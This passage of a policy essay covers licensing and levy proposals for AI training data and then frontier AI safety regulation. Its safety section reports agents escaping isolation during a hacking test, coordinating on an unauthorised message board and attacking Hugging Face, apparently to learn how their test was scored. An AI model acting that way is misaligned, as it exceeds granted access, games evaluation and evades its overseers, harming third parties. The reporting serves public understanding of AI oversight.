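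The music deals resemble the record companies' early streaming licences, because the owners both charge for the product and limit how people use it. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that such agreements do not show that musicians consented or received fair pay. The agreements also do not settle the claims of copyright owners who did not sign them. In publishing, it may be unclear who can sell the licence. Samuelson points out that many authors signed their contracts before anyone had thought of AI training, so both author and publisher may claim the right.

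Alsup's ruling also limits what a publisher can charge. If he is right, a developer that dislikes the publisher's price can buy one printed copy of the book, scan it and train on it. The cost of buying and scanning that copy then caps the value of permission alone, much as the two-cent royalty did for songs. Publishers can charge more for things a developer cannot get by scanning, such as clean digital files, news not yet published or permission to quote long passages.

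Collecting societies offer licences too. In 2024 GEMA published terms under which generative AI companies would pay 30% of their net income, and the Swedish society STIM launched an AI licence for music in 2025. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses copying by American businesses, also offers AI licences. Samuelson doubts that it and similar bodies hold enough rights for training on the scale developers need. These bodies also do not hold copies of the works, which is one reason developers deal directly with publishers. Outside music, few fields have a society that could license AI training.

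APRA AMCOS, the songwriters' society for Australia and New Zealand, summed up its experience with OpenAI as "Four years, not one phone call and no intention to pay" (APRA AMCOS).

Voluntary licences can also affect the lawsuits. In an earlier case over photocopied journal articles, a court ruled against the oil company Texaco partly because it could have bought a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists agreements to show a "robust and expanding" market for AI licences, which helps owners argue that developers could have paid. Developers call this argument circular, because an owner's willingness to sell a licence does not prove that anyone needs one. The California judges accepted the developers' view. A ruling the other way would make each new deal evidence against developers that had not signed one.

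Licensing could also protect the companies that can afford it. Lyons warns that licence fees would be another barrier for start-ups that already must buy expensive chips, and would favour companies with large collections of their own data.

### How far the Napster comparison goes

In March 2024, Lyons compared generative AI to Napster and predicted that copyright owners might eventually be paid, as they were when streaming replaced file sharing. After the Anthropic settlement, someone quoted in the *New York Times* called the settlement generative AI's "Napster moment". Annemarie Bridy disagreed on the 2025 panel recorded by Rosenblatt and colleagues. Google, where she is senior copyright counsel and works on the company's generative AI lawsuits, has a large stake in the question.

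Bridy sees three differences between file sharing and AI. Two judges had accepted a fair use defence for AI training, while Napster never had a convincing one. AI helps people make new works, whereas file sharing moved existing songs around. AI is also a platform that could support many thousands of applications, rather than a technology with one narrow use like file sharing.

Bridy's point about fair use looked stronger before the ROSS decision. Howie Singer, a former Warner Music executive who advises the record industry's trade association on AI, replied that record companies had also lost file-sharing cases before they won in the Supreme Court. Bridy answered that they had beaten Napster right away. Singer also noted that the California authors had shown no infringing outputs, whereas the film studio suing the image generator Midjourney had published pictures of Batman that it had generated.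 A developer may therefore win on training but still lose over its model's outputs.

Many owners also worry about AI's ability to make new works. Bobby Rosenbloum, the digital music lawyer, told the panel that video recorders, downloads and streaming threatened how films and songs were distributed, whereas AI competes with the films and songs themselves. Listeners who shared files still wanted the record companies' hits, but a novelist who licenses a book for training may be helping to produce its replacement. The $2,500 an author receives from the HarperCollins deal pays for the use of an existing book, but it may not make up for lower sales of the next one.

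AI's many uses make it harder to set a royalty. A share of revenue might suit Suno, which sells only music. But people also use chatbots to write code and emails, and nobody knows how much of a subscription should go to novelists. Even for music, Rosenbloum said, developers cannot tell which songs contributed to a particular output, so any division of the money would be somewhat arbitrary. No existing statutory licence covers training, so developers cannot fall back on a rate set by law.

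Napster also had much less bargaining power, and its $1 billion offer did not keep it in business. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion without getting a licence, but it stayed in business and kept a ruling that training was fair use. Napster needed particular hits, whereas a developer training a chatbot can usually do without any one publisher's books. Developers of song generators are in a position closer to Napster's, because a few companies own much of the popular music they would want to train on.

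Singer expected record companies to make AI deals more readily than they had licensed file sharing, because streaming's growth is slowing in rich countries. But he said some developers thought they needed no licence and so did not want to negotiate.

### When rivals copy the models

Developers object, however, when competitors train on their models' outputs. In this practice, known as distillation, a company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Next Web reported that American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of doing this on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

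Distillation is not illegal in itself, and copyright gives developers little protection against it because, as Rosenbloum noted on the panel, current law does not cover purely AI-generated output. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on their terms of service, which restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Both companies thus claim by contract a right to refuse the use of their outputs for training, while arguing that copyright law gives authors no such right over their work.

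Developers can argue that learning from published text should be free while restricting training on their own models' text, without strictly contradicting themselves. A customer agrees to the developer's terms when opening an account, whereas a novelist has no contract with a company that buys her book second-hand. A distilled model, trained on another model's output, may also compete directly with the original, as ROSS did with Westlaw. But many authors make the same complaint about AI-generated books, and developers will find it harder to explain why their own models' text is different.

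## Compulsory licences and levies proposed for AI training

Private licences reach few of the people whose work AI developers copy. An Indian government committee, a European think tank and the French developer Mistral have each called for laws requiring developers to pay. Under the two detailed plans, developers could train on most works they can lawfully obtain and would pay a share of their revenue into a fund. Creators would have a right to payment, but most could no longer refuse to let developers train on their work.

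### India's mandatory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) reports that most technology companies asked the committee for an exception that would let them train on copyrighted works for free, and a few supported an exception with an opt-out. Content industry representatives unanimously wanted voluntary licensing.

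The committee rejected both and in December 2025 proposed a compulsory blanket licence instead. It thought free training would undermine copyright and leave creators, especially smaller ones, with little control or compensation, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*.

Under one proposed compulsory licence, a developer with lawful access to a work could train on it without asking the owner, and owners could not withhold their works. The developer would owe nothing until its AI system began to earn money. It would then pay a fixed percentage of its worldwide revenue, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). A government-appointed committee would set the percentage.

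Developers would have to file summaries of the types and sources of their training data. Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime* expects the committee to review the rate about every three years, and expects the rate to be open to challenge in court. Regular reviews would avoid a long freeze like that of the piano-roll royalty. A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies, which would pay owners once a year, but only for works they had registered. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the plan, asks why the committee went so far to benefit an intermediary instead of authors.

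Neither industry got what it had asked for. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents American copyright owners, told the Indian government that the plan was "one-size-fits-all" and heavily favoured AI companies. In *India AI copyright paper*, the lawyer Essenese Obhan questions the committee's claim that poor access to copyrighted works raises "major public interest concerns", arguing that the models belong to private companies.

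The plan has since stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not prepared its second paper, on AI outputs, which it had promised by February. Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has issued the first Indian decision on whether AI training infringes copyright. In *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Srinivas and Vinu (2026) call the decision a narrow escape for OpenAI.

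### A European levy

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for computer analysis unless the owner has opted out by expressly reserving the right, for example in a form that software can read. Only owners who opt out can demand a licence, so the others get no payment. The EU's highest court is considering how far this exception extends.

The AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy on its own industry earlier in 2026, according to *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) by the think tank Open Future. Open Future argues that licensing mostly takes place between the largest developers and the largest content owners, which leaves smaller developers out. A levy on revenue would charge Mistral less than its bigger American rivals and give it the same access to training material.

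Open Future published its own, more detailed plan in November 2026. It consulted Mistral and another European developer, Black Forest Labs, but takes sole responsibility for the plan. Any company that sells access in the EU to AI models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its revenue from those sales, wherever it trained the models. In return, owners could no longer use Article 4 to keep such content out of training. Researchers would not have to pay, nor would developers that release open-source models, until somebody sold access to those models.

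Most of the fund would go to creators and other copyright owners through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers that they could not sign away. A fixed share would go to institutions that maintain public information, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

For example, at a rate of 2%, a company with €1 billion of EU revenue would owe €20 million. If the institutions' share were 30%, they would receive €6 million and the collecting societies €14 million, before administration costs. Both percentages are hypothetical, since Open Future names no rate and has left the shares open. It also hasn't settled how to measure use when it treats a company as supplying access, presumably because many companies build a model into another product rather than sell it separately. Spotify's audiobook bundle shows how much money can depend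 on such a definition.

| | India's committee | Open Future |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers that earn money from AI | Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU |
| On what base | Worldwide revenue | EU revenue from model access |
| Who collects | CRCAT | One EU fund |
| Who receives | Owners of registered works | Creators and other owners, plus libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters |
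| Can owners refuse? | No | Only by putting work behind a paywall or other access control |

A similar scheme can work by contract on a small scale. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, uses only material licensed by the copyright owners. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* calls this a levy by contract, but points out that a contract cannot make anyone join. The large commercial developers earn most of the money that would make such a system worthwhile, and they would never join voluntarily. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes making them join by allowing developers to train and sell models in the UK only if they pay a levy and accept audits.

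### Peukert's economic model

Peukert makes the most developed economic case for a compulsory licence in his study for the European Parliament. He argues that because paying for an existing book cannot affect whether it was written, payment is useful for encouraging new works, which developers need as their training data goes out of date.

In his model, the value of AI to its users depends on the works available for training:

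**A = D × σ^γ × μ^m**

A measures how much users are willing to pay for AI. D is the stock of existing works, and σ (sigma) is the share of that stock that developers can use. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much gaps in coverage matter. Freshness, μ (mu), is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone stale, capped at 1. The exponent m determines how much freshness matters.

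Peukert sets γ at 2.88 because withdrawals tend to remove particular kinds of work. If owners withdraw 2% of all works, A therefore falls by almost 6% (0.98^2.88 ≈ 0.943). If creators then produce only 78.6% of the new works needed, and m is 0.5, A falls by a further 11% (0.786^0.5 ≈ 0.887).

A royalty can restore freshness. Developers pay a percentage of their sales, r, into a pool, and administration takes a fraction, τ (tau):

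**Money for creators = (1 − τ) × r × sales**

If the royalty is too low, creators make too few new works and the stock goes stale. The best royalty is the lowest rate at which the pool pays for enough new works to bring μ up to 1 and keep the stock fresh, because a higher rate only raises prices.

A compulsory licence ranks first because it gives developers access to every work and pays creators just enough to fund new ones. A free exception also gives access to every work but provides no money for new ones, and letting owners opt out reduces the number of works available. A licensing market pays creators, but negotiations are expensive, and owners can charge much more than new works cost to produce.

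### The model's results

Peukert uses American data on the value of AI from experiments in which Brynjolfsson and Collis offered people real money to give up AI tools. The results suggest that AI was worth about $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid, compared with industry revenue of $7 billion. Peukert also assumes that 1.5% of training data becomes outdated each month, and that administration costs 10% of royalties, about the average for the 19 European collecting societies whose figures he found.

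| Rule | Total benefit per year | What creators gain from royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence at the best rate | $98.8 billion | $3 million after the cost of extra works |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion after costs |
| Free exception | $79.8 billion | Nothing |
| Free exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion | Nothing |
| Licensing market on creators' best terms | $63.6 billion | $43.0 billion |

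These figures help explain why owners oppose the rule that ranks first. Under the compulsory licence, creators would receive about $2.2 billion but spend nearly all of it making the extra works. In a market with equal bargaining power, they would gain $32.2 billion. Most of that money would come from users, whose benefit would fall from $96.7 billion to $54.9 billion. Peukert considers this a poor trade because he values a dollar equally whoever receives it, though a novelist might disagree.

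Peukert calls the best royalty "modest", but his figures imply that it is roughly half of sales. Royalties and collection costs come to about $2.4 billion, and developers keep about $2.3 billion. By comparison, American streaming services pay songwriters and publishers about 15% of revenue. The rate is high partly because Peukert set sales before royalties at about $2.25 billion, well below the industry's $7 billion. At $7 billion, the same payment would be about a third of sales, and the share would fall further as the industry grew.

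The cost of new works is also very uncertain. The model measures the stock on an arbitrary scale of about 404 units and prices each new unit at $1.64, which Peukert takes from an estimate of the cost of producing a song. That figure is a poor guide to what a novel or a newspaper investigation costs. He says the dollar results illustrate how the model works and warns against using them as policy advice.

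### Why uploads fell by a fifth

The compulsory licence does better than a free exception in the model mainly because Peukert assumes that unpaid training discourages new work. Total benefit rises roughly with the square of A, because more valuable AI attracts more users and benefits each of them more. An 11% fall in A therefore cuts total benefit by about 21%, which accounts for most of the $19 billion gap between the two rules.

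One estimate of that effect comes from Unsplash, a photography platform that released images for commercial AI use. Peukert and colleagues compared contributors whose photos were in the release with those whose photos were not, and estimated that uploads fell by about 21%. New photos also became less varied and less novel. Lin found a 21% fall on another platform that used its contributors' material for training, compared with one that did not. Goldberg and Lam found that uploads of images made without AI fell by about 20% after a platform began to accept AI-generated ones.

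Three studies with different methods found almost the same effect. But the photographers in Goldberg and Lam's study also faced new competition from AI-generated images, which could discourage them even if developers paid to train on their work. None of the studies establishes why people uploaded less.

Some contributors may also have moved elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI but rose on a competitor that banned it. If photographers switched platforms, the total supply of new photos fell by less than a fifth. Results from a photography platform are also weak evidence about novelists or journalists, who have different costs and other sources of income.

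A royalty helps only if people create more when they earn more. Peukert cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect a higher income. After parts of Italy received copyright law under Napoleon, composers there wrote more and better operas. Both findings suggest that income affects creative work, but neither shows how much new work a royalty on AI would produce.

### What would reverse the ranking

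If freshness did not matter, m would be zero. New works would then add nothing to the value of AI, so a free exception would beat the licence. News goes stale within days, but literature and scientific research stay useful for much longer. Developers might also find ways to improve their models with less new human work. Peukert doubts that AI-generated training data can fully replace human work, because models trained on such data can deteriorate.

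High collection costs or a lack of competition between developers would also favour a free exception. Peukert's calibration is based on near-perfect competition. If a few companies dominated the market, the same royalty would do more damage by raising prices and driving users away, and the best rate could fall to nearly zero. Frontier AI has few developers, so this is a serious weakness, and it is why he recommends strong competition policy alongside the licence.

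The regulator could also set the wrong rate. In the model, a small overcharge does little harm because the stock of works stays fresh and prices rise only slightly. An undercharge does more harm because it directly reduces the number of new works. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side. A large enough mistake in either direction would make the licensing market the better choice.

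The model also assumes that the money pays for new works. A fund that paid for every work in a catalogue, as ASCAP does, would send much of its money to the owners of old works. Peukert says a compulsory licence could be limited to future works, but owners of existing catalogues would probably oppose that version most strongly.

### Lawmakers who prefer voluntary licences

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned Peukert's study. Nicola Lucchi's separate legal study for the same committee also recommended statutory payments through collecting societies. But Parliament took the opposite position in March 2026, in a resolution that passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*).

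In the resolution, which is not law, the European Parliament (2026) opposes any framework in which developers obtain "a global licence" for training "in exchange for a flat-rate payment". The phrase recalls the French licence globale for file sharing. In the same paragraph, Parliament asks the European Commission to look for a way to pay owners promptly for past uses, which a hasty reader could mistake for support for a levy.

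Open Future might argue that the resolution does not rule out its plan, because a percentage of revenue is not a flat sum. However, Parliament also wants owners and developers to negotiate the price, and insists that owners remain free to refuse. It favours voluntary collective licences for each sector. For the press, it suggests that societies could act for every owner who has not chosen to license individually, which is close to an extended collective licence.

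The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) contains no commitment to a levy. The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive and will explore ways to make licensing easier.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) also prefers voluntary licensing. It warns that Congress could prevent more flexible arrangements from developing if it adopted a compulsory licence too soon. Where voluntary licences prove unworkable, the Office considers extended collective licensing less intrusive than a compulsory licence, and says it would not freeze rates. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, likewise argue that collecting societies are "uniquely equipped" to help creators earn money from AI. Their paper was published by the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences.

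Both institutions have good reason to let the market develop first, since AI licensing is only a few years old. But voluntary licences may keep favouring large owners however long lawmakers wait. In Peukert's data on a large image collection, only about seven owners in 10,000 had opted in to AI training.

### Tracing value to a single work

A levy fund needs a way to divide its money, and there is no accepted method for measuring how much one book contributes to a model. YouTube can compare an uploaded song with a recording, but a chatbot's answer usually contains no recognisable copy of any work.

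Researchers can instead run an ablation study, which means training a model with and without certain material and comparing the results. Peukert recommends such tests, but training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, so nobody could repeat them for every book. The result would also depend on what else was in the training data. If two encyclopaedias cover the same facts, removing either one makes little difference, so each looks worthless, even though removing both could make the model much worse.

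Peukert and Lucchi both accept that tracking individual works is unrealistic, and propose using data on larger groups of works to help divide the money. Ablation studies on smaller models might show, for example, that news contributes more than photographs. A collecting society for the press could then divide its share by readership. ASCAP uses a similarly rough method to divide its radio fees.

A fund can therefore collect money without an exact method for dividing it, but any simple rule will be easy to exploit. If the fund pays for each registered work, someone could register thousands of AI-generated books. Payments could also be very small. If a fund collected $1 billion, spent 10% on administration and divided the rest equally among 100 million works, each would earn $9.

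### Charges that add up across borders

Several countries could each charge a developer for the same training. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $10 billion, including $500 million from India. If India charged 1% of worldwide revenue, the developer would owe $100 million, which is 20% of its Indian revenue. If 20 countries had the same rule, the developer would owe 20% of its worldwide revenue.

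Open Future's proposal avoids this problem by charging only for sales in the EU. If every country charged 1% of local revenue, a developer would owe no more than 1% of its total revenue. Rates could differ between countries, but the developer would know what it owed in each, and a single European fund would spare it from dealing with 27 national ones. Collecting societies already send royalties across borders, so a Brazilian novelist could in principle receive money from a European fund.

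Because India's base is worldwide revenue, a company cannot reduce the charge by recording its Indian sales in another country. That is its one advantage, but charging on worldwide revenue is a crude way to solve a tax-avoidance problem.

### Publishers, authors and everyone else

A fund may pay the wrong people even if it divides its money sensibly between works. Peukert reports that publishers and other intermediaries take a large share of copyright income, and that societies pay relatively little to artists other than a few stars. This weakens his argument, because an author may not write anything new if the publisher keeps the money.

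A statute can specify who receives the money, as American law does for internet radio. Open Future's guaranteed share would do the same for AI, and the ban on signing away the claim would stop publishers from taking the share back by contract. Publishers could still offer lower advances to authors who expect levy income. *Remuneration for AI Training* (2026) argues that payment rules in Europe should support quality journalism by humans, which also depends on whether the money reaches reporters.

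Paying only copyright owners would also leave out others whose work developers use. Volunteers write Wikipedia without expecting royalties, and libraries pay to digitise old books that are out of copyright. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises India's plan because it gives such projects nothing. Open Future would pay for them out of the same fund, which would leave less for authors. Its argument is based more on maintaining public information than on copyright.

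### Owners who want to refuse

Some copyright owners do not want to license their works for AI training at any price the law is likely to set. The Copyright Alliance argues that compulsory licences severely devalue works. Other owners may object on principle.

Peukert responds to the Ninth Circuit's reasons for refusing Napster a compulsory royalty. He argues that AI, unlike piracy, produces large benefits for society, so the law should help developers continue. When an owner refuses to license a work, the training data becomes less representative, which makes AI worse for everyone, and the owner has no reason to take that loss into account. He adds that giving owners full bargaining power would lower the total benefit by $35 billion compared with the compulsory licence.

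Those are reasons for overriding refusals, but they offer little to a writer who objects on principle. Open Future would let owners keep work out of the scheme by restricting access to it. That suits a newspaper with subscribers, but it is much less useful to an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients and would have to restrict access to it to opt out.

Peukert does not test a paid licence with an opt-out. In his model, the opt-out performs worst partly because it comes with no royalty. Only about 2% of owners in his data had opted out, so a fund that paid the other 98% could still support new works, and the payments would give owners a reason to stay in. Extended collective licensing would work much like a paid licence with an opt-out, although a few large owners with valuable catalogues might still leave to negotiate their own deals.

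## Safety rules negotiated with frontier AI developers

A levy on AI training might pay an illustrator for her work, but it would not stop a model from breaking into another company's computers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and were supposed to be isolated. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

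California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In such a lawsuit, a court examines a developer's precautions only after they have failed. Several other arrangements are meant to set precautions in advance, and developers have helped write many of them.

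### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants and discussed the drafts with developers in separate workshops. Companies can sign the copyright and safety chapters independently. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

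A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write down how it will identify dangers, such as a model helping someone with biological weapons, and what level of risk it will not accept. It must test its models against those limits and protect the models from theft. It must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each new model and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

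In return, the developer gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that stays out has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Signing gives less protection than a true safe harbour, because the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, but developers do not need its permission to release one. They decide whether a model is safe enough, using criteria they wrote.

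### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The White House reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) notes that the framework protected the companies' intellectual property and that the threshold for testing was classified.

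On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a broader agreement, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. First, a company puts controls on its models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

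The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held its first board review.

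The auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before any auditing had begun. The auditor might also have nothing definite to check until the company's own standards arrive a month later.

A company that breaks its promises under the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies get no formal benefit either, though they keep control over their own standards and may hope to put off legislation. The White House also helped broker the 1971 cable television agreement, but the FCC turned that agreement's main terms into binding rules the following year. The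 AI accord mentions possible future legislation but commits no one to it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

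OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter a great deal if a warning about a model appeared after the model's release.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is more like an examiner's than their authority is. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and they can call on a regulator with power to punish it, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continuing agreement, and its only recourse is to publish what it finds. Publication still has some force, as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack showed. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues in *With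 AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that a law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

### State laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which makes some of their promises legally binding. They must generally report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, much lower than Europe's maximum. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

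This approach depends on what a developer writes in its framework and on whether the state can tell if the developer is following it. A vague framework is easy to obey, and a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk. A year after SB 53 passed, much still depended on how officials carried it out. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that their choices will affect AI policy in the rest of the United States and abroad.

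Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise thresholds based on training computation, such as the one in SB 53. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the same threshold in an earlier California bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount on AI research. A law could then cover everything a company does, including its use of unreleased models. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

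### Bills before Congress

Besides endorsing other people's bills, Anthropic showed members of Congress a confidential draft of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the draft's terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

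Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Requiring the risk to be imminent is a serious weakness, because a model might be dangerous for months before anyone misused it, and by then nobody could recall copies that people had downloaded.

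By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Permission needed before release? | Who tests the models? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
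| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Yes | Independent verification organisations | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on the pace of development, and liability for models' unintended actions |

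The MONITOR Act comes closest to the radio permits of 1927, since a developer would need approval before releasing a model. Under the other two, the government would have to step in to stop a release. This difference matters most when officials are short of time or evidence. If they had not finished examining a model, its developer could release it under the FRONTIER Act but not under the MONITOR Act. But a slow office could also hold back a harmless model for months under the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, presumably because developers already submit models for testing before release.

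The SAFE AI Act draft would give government the most control over companies' internal work. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Officials could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities, or require people to oversee AI systems that do AI research. Developers would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem.

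None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. An earlier draft in June, from Representative Lori Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Developers have an obvious interest in one national rule, so Congress could offer them the override in return for accepting regulation, but the December proposals would regulate them without it.

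All three are unlikely to pass soon. Only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican sponsor, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Another proposal would offer developers protection from lawsuits, which they want more directly. Ball (2025) proposed it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shortly before he joined the White House science office. He drew heavily on a paper about "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

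The proposal concerns torts, which are wrongful acts that injure people or damage their property and that victims can sue over. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that empties strangers' bank accounts. The victims can sue the criminal, who may be penniless or impossible to find. They may also be able to sue the chatbot's developer for failing to take reasonable care, though the law on this is unsettled. Ball's plan would normally protect a certified developer from liability for a customer's misuse.

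A legislature would first create a public commission to license private certifiers. A certifier would need technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry. It would publish safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to apply for certification. It would audit each certified developer once a year and could withdraw the certificate from any that broke the standards. The commission would periodically review the certifiers and could close down any that had been negligent, for example by ignoring their clients' violations.

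A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would cover only customers' misuse, so people could still sue over harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball thinks a developer should probably be liable, for example, if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people online. A certificate would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face. Laws on matters such as consumer protection and civil rights would still apply.

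Ball also suggests weaker versions. The protection might stop at a certain number of deaths or at $500 million in property damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise.

The plan resembles a compulsory licence because the law takes away a person's claim without their consent and sets conditions for the company that benefits. But a songwriter who loses the right to refuse a recording still receives a royalty. The fraud victim would lose a possible claim to compensation and get from the developer only a lower chance of being defrauded, if the audits work. In that respect the plan is closer to YouTube's safe harbour.

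American vaccine policy offers a way to fill this gap. Vaccine makers are protected from many lawsuits, but people injured by vaccines can claim from a public compensation programme. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of that programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half of tort awards, where much of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He uses these figures to criticise lawsuits, but they are also a good argument for adding a compensation fund to his own plan, which lacks one.

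### The case for private certifiers

Ball mainly argues that AI will become a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. An AI model has even more uses, so almost any harm might look foreseeable in court. He compares the developer to someone who discovers and sells spring water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything the apes later do.

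The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a telephone company does not design what its callers say, whereas developers train their models to refuse some requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists this monitoring among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. His argument is stronger for freely downloadable models, because developers cannot monitor how those are used, and a court might count every such release against them, however careful they had been.

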